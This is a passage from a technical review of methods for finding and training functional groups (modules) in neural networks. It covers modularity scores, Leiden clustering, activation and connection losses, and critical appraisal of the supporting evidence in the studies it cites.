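Moving one unit into the wrong group lowers Q to 0.06, and putting all six units in one group gives a Q of 0. For k equal groups, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/k even if the groups are perfectly separate, so the limit for two groups is 0.5. A layer with more groups can therefore reach a higher Q without its groups being better separated.

Finding the division with the highest Q takes too much computation for all but small networks, so researchers approximate it. Lange and colleagues begin with a method from Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* that repeatedly uses eigenvectors to split groups in two, keeping a split only if it raises Q. They then pick units at random and try moving each to another group, occasionally accepting a slightly worse arrangement in case it leads to a better one. The search determines the number of groups, so the user doesn't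 choose it.

*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) showed that maximising Q can miss small groups, even obvious ones, if the network is large enough. Suppose a layer has 300 units in 100 groups of three, with a similarity of 0.8 inside groups and 0 across them, except that one unit in group A has a similarity of 0.1 with one unit in group B. Merging A and B raises Q, because even this weak link exceeds the similarity expected between two small groups in such a large layer. In a layer containing only those two groups, the same link would not merge them. The survey *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that a few false links can merge unrelated groups for this reason. Similarities measured on a finite set of inputs will contain many such links.

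### Leiden community detection with a resolution setting

For years, the Louvain algorithm was the most popular way to maximise Q on large networks. It moves one unit at a time to whichever group raises Q most, then treats each group as a single unit and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that it can leave a group disconnected by moving away the unit that connected its parts. In their tests, up to 25% of groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split groups before the next round, and they proved that its groups are always connected.

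Leiden can maximise Q, but it can also maximise a different score, the Constant Potts Model, which avoids Q's problem with small groups:

score = sum over groups of [similarity inside the group − resolution × number of pairs in the group]

Each pair counts once here. A group is worth keeping together if its average similarity exceeds the resolution. The six units score 4.8 − 6 × resolution as two groups, 5.7 − 15 × resolution as one group, and 0 as six separate units. Two groups therefore score highest for any resolution between 0.1, the similarity across groups, and 0.8, the similarity within them.

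Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with this score on their z-scores at 14 resolutions from 0.25 to 2,048, each of which produced its own set of groups. Groups from the best single resolution, 256, accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 5.7% of new prompts. Combining the groups from six resolutions raised this to 10.3%, and using all 14 added almost nothing more.

### How many groups, and whether a unit can have more than one

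All four methods find the two groups when the similarities are 0.8 and 0.1, but they disagree at 0.24 and 0.10, the averages from the study of semantic roles.

| Method | Setting | 0.8 inside, 0.1 across | 0.24 inside, 0.10 across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Cut-off of 0.5 | Two groups | Six separate units |
| Normalised spectral | Number of groups from the largest jump in eigenvalues | Two groups | One group |
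| Maximising Q | None | Two groups (Q = 0.34) | Two groups (Q = 0.12) |
| Leiden, Constant Potts Model | Resolution of 0.5 | Two groups | Six separate units |

Leiden with a resolution of 0.2 and hierarchical clustering with a cut-off of 0.8 would each find two groups in both cases. The number of groups therefore depends heavily on the settings when similarities are weak, and a paper that reports a single number should also report how it changes with the settings.

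Choosing the number of groups by hand can also produce groups of very uneven size. Yu and colleagues divided Qwen2.5 models into 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. They measured how balanced the group sizes were with a score that would fall 16-fold between 5 and 20 groups if the groups stayed equal in size. With k-means on the 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell about 150-fold, so some groups were tiny. Their own method balances the sizes by design, so its evenly sized groups are not evidence that the model itself is evenly divided.

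Louvain also involves randomness, so it can return different groups each time it runs on the same network. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) ran it 100 times, counted how often each pair landed in the same group, and clustered those counts. This makes the groups more stable, but they can still be an artefact of the similarity measure.

These methods usually assign each unit to exactly one group. If we add a seventh unit to the example, with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other six, maximising Q puts it in one of the two groups. Q is 0.21 either way, so the choice is arbitrary. If the unit could belong half to each group, Q would rise to 0.22. The formula allows partial membership, and Lange and colleagues found cases where partial membership gave the highest Q, but in their experiments they assigned each unit to a single group.

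Yu and colleagues defend putting each unit in only one group as a simplification that captures the unit's primary function, and other functions can be added later. This is reasonable if most units have one main function, but it hides the most important fact about a unit like the seventh, that it connects two groups. Shilov and colleagues partly solve this problem by pooling several resolutions, so that a unit can belong to a different group at each one.

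### What drives a unit and what it affects

The measures described so far compare how units respond to inputs. Lange and colleagues call these "upstream" measures and contrast them with "downstream" ones, which compare how units affect the output. They wanted to know whether both kinds produce the same groups.

The researchers trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images with 784 pixels each. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For each network, they varied the strength of one of three common training techniques. Weight decay penalises the squares of the connection weights, an L1 penalty penalises their absolute sizes, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, which left 249, and also analysed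 500 untrained networks for comparison.

For each hidden layer they calculated similarity in four basic ways:

- Covariance (upstream): whether two units' activations vary together across images.
- Input sensitivity (upstream): whether the same small changes to the pixels would change both units.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): whether small changes to the two units would shift the ten output scores in the same pattern.
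- Loss Hessian (downstream): whether changing one unit alters how much the other affects the training loss.

All four measures ignore the sign of the result. Each also has a normalised version, which divides a pair's similarity by the square root of the product of the two units' similarities to themselves. For covariance, this gives the absolute Pearson correlation. The researchers maximised Q separately for each of the eight resulting measures.

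Upstream measures generally grouped units in similar ways, and so did downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The comparison always used the same layer of the same network, so the difference came from the measures.

Two units could respond to the same feature of the input but affect the output differently. For example, both might respond to a loop at the top of a digit, while one raises the score for 9 and the other raises the score for 8. Two other units might respond to different strokes and both raise the score for 7.

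Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence of something the networks learned. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of measure only slightly.

Before running the experiment, the researchers had made four predictions, and all of them failed to some degree.

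| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many units | Dropout raised Q more than either other technique, especially for upstream measures |
| Weight decay would have little effect on Q | Weight decay raised Q |
| An L1 penalty would raise Q by making connections sparse | The effect was surprisingly weak |
| All eight measures would give broadly consistent results | Upstream and downstream measures gave different groups |

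Q can rise because a layer has more groups or because its existing groups are more distinct. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, so Lange and colleagues concluded that it had made the units within each group more alike, almost copies of each other. They reasonably suggest that, because dropout may switch off any unit at any training step, it helps to have another unit that passes on the same information.

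These networks are tiny and the task is easy, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution. The number of groups supports that doubt, since it was usually between two and six and mostly about the same in trained and untrained networks. The study is still good evidence that upstream similarity can't substitute for downstream similarity, because one clear counterexample refutes the assumption that they always match.

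Recent theory on learned directions supports the distinction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two sparse autoencoder features can always fire together and have perpendicular decoder vectors, or have identical decoder vectors and never fire together. They also derived a formula for the similarity of two features' effects on the output, which holds when the rest of the model acts approximately linearly:

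similarity of effects = similarity of activations × similarity of output directions

To score high on this measure, two features must fire together and also have similar output directions. If their activation similarity is 0.9 but the similarity of their output directions is 0.1, their score is 0.09.

Other researchers have started to measure input and output separately or to group units by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each learned feature one score for its relation to the input tokens and another for its relation to the output. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) groups units by synergy, meaning that removing them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. It reports more synergy in its groups than in those from ordinary clustering. This is unsurprising, since its method looks for synergy, but it suggests that units can work together without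 responding alike.

### Why a high Q need not mean separate functions

The dropout result shows the main reason for caution, which is that Q can rise simply because a layer becomes more repetitive. Suppose the six units start with similarities of 0.4 inside groups and 0.1 across them, which gives a Q of 0.23. If training turns the members of each group into near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, Q rises to 0.36, even though the groups contain the same units and the similarity across them is still 0.1.

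Q also does not depend on the overall level of similarity, because the formula divides everything by the total. Similarities of 0.08 and 0.01 would give a Q of 0.34, the same as in the original example, even though units with a correlation of 0.08 have almost nothing in common. Changing the similarity measure can change Q even when the network stays the same. Squaring the correlations, as Hod and colleagues do before clustering, turns 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.64 and 0.01 and raises Q from 0.34 to 0.48. Q values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same measure.

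The expected part of the formula is questionable too. It comes from the study of networks with random links, and Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that it also suits units that behave alike. MacMahon and Garlaschelli show that, for correlations, the usual expectation is inconsistent with how correlation matrices behave and biases the search for groups, more so when the true groups differ greatly in size.

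Their alternative bases its expectation on random data. For N unrelated units measured on T inputs, almost all eigenvalues of the correlation matrix would lie below (1 + √(N/T))². For 64 units and 10,000 inputs the limit is 1.17, and the method treats only larger eigenvalues as structure. It can also remove a component shared by all the units, such as a general rise in activation for high-contrast pictures. MacMahon and Garlaschelli tested the method on share prices, but the reasoning applies to any correlation matrix, including one from a network's activations.

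## Training with a loss on activations so that groups appear

Because the groups in an ordinary network can be faint, some researchers add a regulariser that rewards units in the same group for responding alike and units in different groups for responding differently:

total loss = task loss + λ × group loss

The number λ sets how much the groups matter compared with the task. If it is too large, the network neglects the task.

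This approach grew out of attempts to make individual filters easier to interpret. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) used a loss that rewarded each filter in a late layer for firing at one compact spot in pictures of one category and not in pictures of other categories. That works for an animal's head but not for sky or grass, which have no fixed shape. A later method dropped the compact-spot requirement and instead rewarded each filter for firing wherever the other filters in its group fire.

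### The compositional network

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this idea to one late layer of an image network. They define the similarity of two filters as their Pearson correlation plus one, so it is 0 for opposite filters, 1 for unrelated filters and 2 for identical ones. They compare the filters' maps position by position, after the ReLU, so two filters count as alike only if they fire in the same places in the same pictures.

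The loss is minus the sum, over all groups, of a fraction:

group loss = − sum over groups of [similarity within the group / similarity of the group's filters to all filters in the layer]

The table shows the loss for two groups of three filters. Each filter's similarity to itself, which is always 2, counts as well.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation across groups | Fraction for each group | Group loss |
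|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | −1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.63 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The first row has the worst loss, so a network gains nothing by making all its filters identical. The last two rows show that adding one to the correlation makes unrelated filters count as half as similar as identical ones, so the loss reaches −2 only if each group is active where the other is inactive. This suits parts of a picture, since a bird's head and the background never occupy the same pixels. More than two groups can't all be completely opposed. With five groups, for example, the average correlation between them can't fall below −0.25.

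Training alternates between updating the network's weights over all the training images with the groups fixed and regrouping the filters with the weights fixed. Shen and colleagues showed that the regrouping step is exactly the problem that normalised spectral clustering addresses, so an existing clustering algorithm can do it. Adding the number of groups to the loss gives the normalised cut, which divides each group's similarity to the other groups by that group's total similarity and sums the results. In the third row, −1.26 + 2 = 0.74, which is also 9.9/26.7 + 9.9/26.7.

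This loss needs no labels, but for networks that distinguish several categories, Shen and colleagues added a second loss that does. It represents each picture by the average activation of each group and is lower when pictures of the same category have similar averages. Training with this second loss is unsupervised only in the sense that no labels mark where the parts are.

### How well the compositional network did

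Shen and colleagues modified six networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They used pictures of birds (CUB200-2011), faces (CelebA and Helen) and six kinds of animal (PASCAL-Part, which outlines each body part). They chose the number of groups beforehand, using 16 for CelebA and for networks that distinguished several categories, and 5 for the rest. They compared 8 groups with 16 on CelebA and reported, based on pictures, that 16 gave more detailed patterns.

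Their main measure asks whether a filter keeps to one part of the animal. They found the pixels where the filter fires above a threshold, then calculated the share P of those pixels in each labelled region. For birds, the regions were head, torso, legs, tail and background. The score is the entropy of the shares:

entropy = − sum over regions of P × log P

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a filter with 90% of its active pixels on heads and 10% on torsos scores 0.33, and one with its active pixels spread evenly across the five regions scores 1.61. A filter that is active only on the background scores 0, the best possible value.

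The measure scores each filter separately and averages the results, so it can show that the regulariser makes filters easier to describe, but not that a group is easier to understand than its members. A layer could also improve its score by filling up with copies of one good head filter. Shen and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring diversity, the share of pixels on which at least a fifth of the filters fire. In networks with equal diversity, the compositional filters had lower entropy than both ordinary filters and those from Zhang and colleagues' method.

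They also needed a baseline for chance, because even random firing gives an entropy well below 1.61 when the background fills most of the picture. They shuffled an ordinary network's maps between images, so that each map belonged to the wrong picture. They reported that the ordinary filters scored close to this baseline and were not significantly more consistent than random maps.

There is little evidence that this result holds for ordinary networks in general. Shen and colleagues published the comparison as curves, without numbers or a statistical test. In their ordinary VGG and ResNet networks, the layer under study started from fresh weights, and most of these networks only had to separate one category from other pictures. A filter can help with that task without distinguishing a head from a torso.

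Zhang and colleagues' earlier results offer a partial check on Shen and colleagues' statement that ordinary filters are at chance level. They counted how often a filter's active region overlapped substantially with the body part it matched best. On the PASCAL-Part animals, ordinary filters averaged 0.257 in VGG-S, about 0.35 in two other networks and 0.495 in VGG-16. This nearly twofold difference would be surprising if all these filters were at chance level, although chance also depends on how large the active regions are. They also measured how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and a body part varied from picture to picture. All four ordinary networks scored between 0.139 and 0.141, which looks more like a shared chance level. Zhang and colleagues gave no shuffled baseline for either measure, so Shen and colleagues' statement may be true of their own networks and measure,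 but it shouldn't be generalised.

The accuracy cost on PASCAL-Part was usually small:

| Network | One category: ordinary | One category: compositional | Several categories: ordinary | Several categories: compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07% | 96.29% | 87.51% | 86.37% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 97.12% | 89.71% | 87.51% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29% | 97.52% | 91.28% | 91.75% |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70% | 98.14% | 93.48% | 92.66% |

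VGG-16 lost the most. Its drop from 89.71% to 87.51% means about a fifth more errors. DenseNet-121 gained slightly on several categories.

These differences can't be attributed to the regulariser alone. The compositional networks started from the fully trained ordinary ones, so they had extra training, and they treated the edges of the image differently. The two VGG-16 baseline figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, so Shen and colleagues probably reused them, even though the VGG-16 that Shen and colleagues trained had an additional normalisation step. Shen and colleagues also report no spread over seeds.

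Shen and colleagues also plotted the filter maps of one bird network with t-SNE, a method that displays high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and wrote that the compositional maps "seem more clustered" than the ordinary ones. This is only a visual impression, and the training loss had directly rewarded the clustering.

Later papers have used the compositional network as a baseline. *PICNN* (2023), which trains clusters of filters to be specific to one class, found the compositional network relatively weak on two of its datasets. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) raised the network's accuracy on bird species by 7.2% by giving some training pictures more weight.

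### Groups fixed in advance

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide each layer's filters into equal-sized groups in numerical order before training starts, without any clustering. With groups of eight, for example, filters 1 to 8 would form the first group and filters 9 to 16 the second.

Their loss then rewards filters in a group for firing in overlapping regions. The overlap between two filters is the area where both fire divided by the area where at least one does. If one filter covers 40 positions, the other covers 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The loss uses a smooth version of "firing" so that training can increase the overlap gradually. It does not push different groups apart. A second loss keeps each filter's activity close to one spot, and a regulariser on the weights lets training shrink whole groups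 that contribute little.

They measured success with Network Dissection, which compares each filter's active regions with pictures in which people have labelled objects, parts, colours and other concepts. The score is the number of different concepts that a layer's filters match. Copies of the same filter cannot raise this number, so it is a better safeguard against repetition than an average over filters.

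The largest gain was in AlexNet, an early image network, when it was trained to recognise scenes from the Places365 dataset. Summed over its layers, the ordinary version matched 130 concepts and the full method matched 185. But the weight regulariser alone reached 173, so the two activation losses added 12 of the 55 extra concepts. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three versions scored 136, 137 and 141. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that training filters in a group to respond alike helps. The ordinary networks were also pretrained models from public repositories, so their training may have differed in other ways.

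Varshneya and colleagues said accuracy fell by less than one percent in each case, but their figures show slightly larger losses on ImageNet, from 56.30% to 55.09% for AlexNet and from 71.79% to 70.55% for VGG-16. VGG-16's accuracy did not fall on Places365.

### Modules trained with class labels

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) aims to give each class its own part of the network, so that engineers can reuse or replace that part without retraining everything. Its method, MODA, also puts a loss on activations, but it compares inputs rather than units. One loss pushes pictures of the same class to activate similar sets of units, and a second pushes pictures of different classes to activate different sets. A third keeps the number of active units small.

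MODA is supervised, since it requires a class label for every training picture. After training, the module for a class consists of the units that fire on at least 90% of that class's training pictures, so one unit can belong to several modules.

Ngo and colleagues built smaller networks from the modules of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They did this for every combination of two or more classes, without retraining. These networks averaged 94.5% accuracy, against 95.2% for the complete ordinary network on the same tasks. A module contained 2.7% of the original weights on average, and two modules typically shared 1.4% of the original weights, nearly all in the early layers. The modules overlapped by more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers and by less than 0.15% in the last three.

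This is much better evidence of function than similar activations, because the reduced networks had to work without the units outside the modules. But the labels determined in advance what each module was for, so MODA can't find a group that nobody thought to look for. Calling a set of units the "cat" module also doesn't explain how those units recognise a cat.

### Why the loss cannot be its own evidence

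A network trained to form groups will usually form them, whether or not the groups are natural. In Varshneya and colleagues' method, for example, filters 1 to 8 are grouped only because of their numbers, and training then makes them alike. A different numbering would group different filters.

The compositional network starts from measured similarities, but the same problem arises during training. If the first grouping reflects chance correlations, the next round of training strengthens them, and regrouping is then likely to find the same groups. A useful control would apply the same loss to randomly assigned groups. If the filters then matched body parts equally well, the clustering step would have contributed nothing. Shen and colleagues' comparisons with ordinary networks can't show whether the clustering step contributes.

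Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, raise the same objection to topographic networks. Each unit in these networks has a position on an imaginary sheet, and training pushes nearby units to be similar, as neighbouring brain cells often are. Some losses also push distant units to be dissimilar. Truong and Hasson argue that clusters on the sheet are then "mandated by successful training itself" and can't count as an interesting discovery.

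They also found that a network can satisfy a loss on activations without forming useful groups. They arranged 121 units in a square and used a loss that rewarded correlated activations only between immediate neighbours. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths of the loss on handwritten digits, and did the same on CIFAR-10. The networks satisfied the loss partly by making some pairs of units almost identical, much as dropout does. At the highest strength on digits, 21% of all pairs had a correlation near 1. The square didn't develop smooth regions of similar units, and neighbouring units differed more than in ordinary networks.

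Any score calculated from the same similarities as the loss has this weakness, including Q and the loss itself. Scores based on labels that people made independently are better, but they must not give credit for near-copies. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) shows how easily a score can do so. Its method is the closest successor to the compositional network and uses the same correlation-plus-one similarity and spectral clustering. It adds a similar loss to a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then chooses the class from those predictions alone.

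One of their scores, group coherence, measures whether the filters in a group all correlate most strongly with the same concept. A loss that makes filters alike can raise this score without making them any better at detecting a concept. For example, a group of identical filters has a coherence of 1, the maximum, even if their highest correlation with any concept is only 0.05. Their second score, concept coverage, measures what fraction of the filters relevant to a concept is in one group.

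| Dataset | Coherence: ordinary | Coherence: with group loss | Coverage: ordinary | Coverage: with group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0.610 | 0.858 | 0.409 | 0.443 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.148 | 0.206 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.243 | 0.264 |

The large gain on birds is mostly in coherence, the score that near-copies can inflate. Coverage rose on all three datasets, which is more encouraging, but every figure comes from a single training run. The added loss did not hurt classification accuracy, which rose from 65.3% to 68.7% on birds.

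Interventions avoid most of the circularity, because a loss on similarity doesn't directly reward the network for relying on a group. People's predictions about new inputs would avoid it too. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) intervened on a much larger model than the earlier studies did. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which handles video, sound and text, with a loss that matches the correlation between two units to their closeness on a shared sheet. They then found the units that responded more to faces than to objects. Suppressing the top 10% of these in the vision part of the model reduced face identification to almost zero, but the model still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before.

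They also trained the same model without the sheet loss, which is the right comparison for judging the loss's effect. On a test combining images, sound and text, the model scored 43.78% with the loss and 43.70% without it. An earlier language model, *TopoLM* (2024), performed worse with a similar loss. Its validation loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for an otherwise identical model without that loss, which makes its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) about 11.5% higher. TopoLM was trained from scratch, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues started from a capable model and trained it to keep its original outputs, which may explain the difference.

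The face result shows that the model relies on those units, but it doesn't show that the loss created the specialisation. The version without the sheet loss matched human brain responses to different kinds of picture about equally well, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can find and switch off specialised units in ordinary models too. The loss may mainly have moved units with similar jobs closer together. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) found a similar result with a loss on weights. That loss increased the influence of selected sets of units on the output but did not make single units more selective.

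## Training with a penalty on connections so that groups appear

The compositional network's loss rewarded similar activations directly. A less direct method is to penalize the connections between groups or keep them weak. Each group then relies mostly on the outputs of its own units, so researchers expect the groups to learn different functions. They hope this will make it possible to study one group at a time and ignore the rest.

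Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, however. Suppose two copies of a digit-recognition network run on the same images, and the output is the average of their answers. No connection links the copies, yet both do the same job. Two signals can also stay separate in the overall computation without separate wiring, if one layer mixes them and the next unmixes them.

### Comparing a network's wiring with shuffled weights

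In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) grouped units by their connections alone, using normalised spectral clustering with the absolute value of the weight between two units as their similarity. Only units in neighbouring layers connect directly, so two units in the same layer are grouped together when they connect strongly to the same units in those layers.

The researchers divided each network into 12 groups and scored the result with the normalised cut. Dividing that score by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads to other groups. A lower share is better, and 12 equal groups chosen at random would have a share of about 92%.

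A low share can arise because a layer has a few large weights and many tiny ones. Clustering can then find a division that avoids cutting most of the large weights, wherever they are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times. A network passed if it scored better than all 50 shuffled copies.

Fully connected networks trained on full-sized pictures of handwritten digits, with no penalty on their weights, passed every time, but by small margins. The share of connection strength between groups was 83.5%, compared with 84.7% for the shuffled copies. After pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, the shares were 74.0% and 76.5%. Dropout and pruning together gave the largest gap, with 69.6% compared with 77.1%. Networks trained with an L1 penalty never passed. With a penalty on squared weights, one of five passed before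 pruning and three of five after.

Comparing a network with its shuffled copies matters most when its raw score looks best. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with an L1 penalty and pruning had a share of only 39%, but its shuffled copies averaged 6%. The network's low score came from its uneven weights, and training had arranged those weights so that the network was harder to divide.

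Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form because different parts of a network compute different things, and three of their experiments bear on this:

- They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves separately here, and these networks beat their shuffled copies by more than networks trained on pairs of identical digits. With pictures of clothing the difference was smaller.
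- They mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, expecting networks to use a different region for each kind of picture and so divide more cleanly than networks trained on either kind alone. The scores instead fell between those for digits and those for lines.
- They trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. All ten networks trained without dropout beat their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real digits.

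The third result gives the most reason to doubt that wiring groups will be meaningful. Random noise has no objects or parts for a group to specialise in, so a network can pass the shuffle test without containing any function that a person could name. The test still rules out one trivial explanation, because networks given more random images than they could memorise did not pass.

### Penalising eigenvalues and planting groups

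Filan and colleagues also tried to strengthen the groups. In spectral clustering, the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero when a network nearly splits into separate groups, so they added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training loss as a regulariser. They trained ten small networks with the regulariser and ten without, each with three hidden layers of 64 units, on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

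| Training | Normalised cut | Average for shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Regularised | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Regularised, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the regulariser lowered the normalised cut but left the networks harder to divide, on average, than their shuffled copies. With pruning, it lowered the cut by 1.60, but the cut of the shuffled copies also fell, by 1.12. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from changing the sizes of the weights rather than arranging them into groups. Filan and colleagues' statement that the networks lost little accuracy is true only without pruning. With pruning, the regularised networks made over 50% more errors than those trained without the regulariser.

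Their second method took less computation and worked better. Before training, they gave each hidden unit one of ten tags at random. They multiplied connections between units with the same tag by 4.6 and all other connections between hidden units by 0.6, which kept the average connection size the same, then trained as usual. On ordinary-sized digits, the pruned networks had a normalised cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled copies, and accuracy hardly changed. In convolutional networks, the tags made little difference, and the researchers did not test the regulariser.

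The tags were random, so the planted groups were initially unrelated to the task. Training still preserved much of the separation between them, with almost no loss in performance. An easy task evidently has so many solutions that a network can learn one that fits groups chosen in advance, as it also can when a loss on activations imposes the groups.

### Making long connections expensive

Brain-Inspired Modular Training gives units positions, so that people can see the groups. As Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) explain in *Seeing is Believing*, connecting distant cells in a brain costs energy and space, whereas an ordinary artificial network has no notion of distance. Their method spaces the units of each layer along a line, stacks the layers, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

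connection cost = sum over connections of length × absolute weight

A connection with a weight of 0.5 would add 0.05 to the penalty if its length were 0.1, and 0.5 if its length were 1. Training therefore removes unhelpful connections and keeps most of the remaining ones short.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave a useful unit far from the units it connects to. So about every 200 training steps, the method checks the most strongly connected units in each layer and swaps one with another unit in the same layer if this lowers the total penalty. Each unit keeps its connections, so a swap doesn't change the network's outputs.

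The clearest demonstration used two formulas, one depending only on the inputs x2 and x4 and the other only on x1 and x3. The trained network split into two visible parts, each using the correct pair of inputs. Because the correct split was known in advance, this is good evidence that the method can reveal the structure of a simple task.

Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as absent or modest. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on three simpler classification tasks stayed at 100%. But on two of the three formula tasks, the error rose by factors of about 8 and 11. Both errors remained small in absolute terms, though someone who needs precise predictions may not consider the loss modest.

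Most of the evidence for modules was visual, and drawings of a network can mislead. A tangled drawing doesn't rule out modules, because swapping units can make it tidy without changing what the network computes. Parts that look separate in a tidy drawing may still depend on each other through weak connections. The thickness of each line shows the connection's weight relative to the largest in the layer, and Liu and colleagues note that the eye can't pick out the thinnest lines. Many weak connections could still matter together.

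An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a drawing of a network isn't enough to establish that its modules work independently. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Its drawing resembled a tree with three separate roots, but removing any one of these three modules cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare this to majority voting, but the comparison seems strained because a majority vote should usually survive the loss of one voter out of three. More likely, each module narrows down the possible answers and the network adds up their evidence.

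Giving units positions may also do more to make functional groups easy to see than to make them form. According to IAIFI, the institute where Liu and colleagues developed the method, a follow-up study found that recurrent networks (which feed signals back into themselves) formed functional groups with an ordinary L1 penalty, but the groups were scattered around the network.

### Forcing arbitrary groups apart

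Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked more directly whether separate wiring produces specialised groups. They divide the units on both sides of a weight matrix into groups and calculate:

clusterability = sum of squared weights inside groups / sum of all squared weights

A clusterability of 1 means that no connection crosses between groups. With k equal groups, the value expected by chance is 1/k. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. For example, if two equal groups have weights of 0.8 within them and 0.4 between them, clusterability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8, although only two-thirds of the absolute connection strength is within the groups.

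Networks trained without the penalty scored poorly on clusterability. Spectral clustering divided a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups with a score of about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. The language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two groups, but only 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Some division into four equal groups must score at least as well as the average random one, so the 0.24 partly reflects the clustering method's failure to find a better division.

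The researchers then added a loss that rewards high clusterability. Starting from groups found by clustering gave no lasting advantage, so they assigned units to four equal groups by their position in the layer, much as Varshneya and colleagues had done with filters. Training separated these arbitrary groups easily, and Pythia's clusterability was 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

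To see what the groups did, Golechha and colleagues ran two kinds of test:

- They kept one group on and switched the other three off. If the network still recognised trucks, that group was sufficient for trucks.
- They switched one group off and kept the other three on. If the network stopped recognising trucks, that group was necessary for trucks.

In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships almost alone. But in the same tests, the groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. The loss reduced the connections between groups but did not make the groups more specialised, so these results do not strongly support training groups apart.

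The group for ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because all three have a pointed front, but they offer the explanation only as an idea for future work. To test it properly, researchers would need to predict the group's effect on other pointed objects before running the experiment.

The results for language models were even less supportive. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma on chemistry questions, and hardly any group specialised in a type of question, with or without the loss. The version trained with the loss also performed worse. In 80% of the examples tested on GPT-2 trained with the loss, no single group was enough to predict the next word, a much worse result than for the ordinary version. One group should often be enough if each group handles its own kind of text.

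Another GPT-2 result isn't evidence for either side, because the paper interprets it in two opposite ways. The main text says that typically only one or two of the modular model's four groups could answer an example alone, but an appendix says that three could do so for many examples.

These findings replaced those of a more optimistic workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), which reported that the loss produced groups with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. Golechha withdrew the preprint in July 2025, explaining that some interpretations of the results were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. The 2025 paper still reports smaller circuits but no longer claims that the loss makes groups specialise.

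### Does a smaller circuit help anyone understand it?

A circuit here is the part of a network needed for one task, such as recognising ships. Golechha and colleagues found the circuit for a class by repeatedly removing connections that did not contribute to recognising it. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the network trained with the loss.

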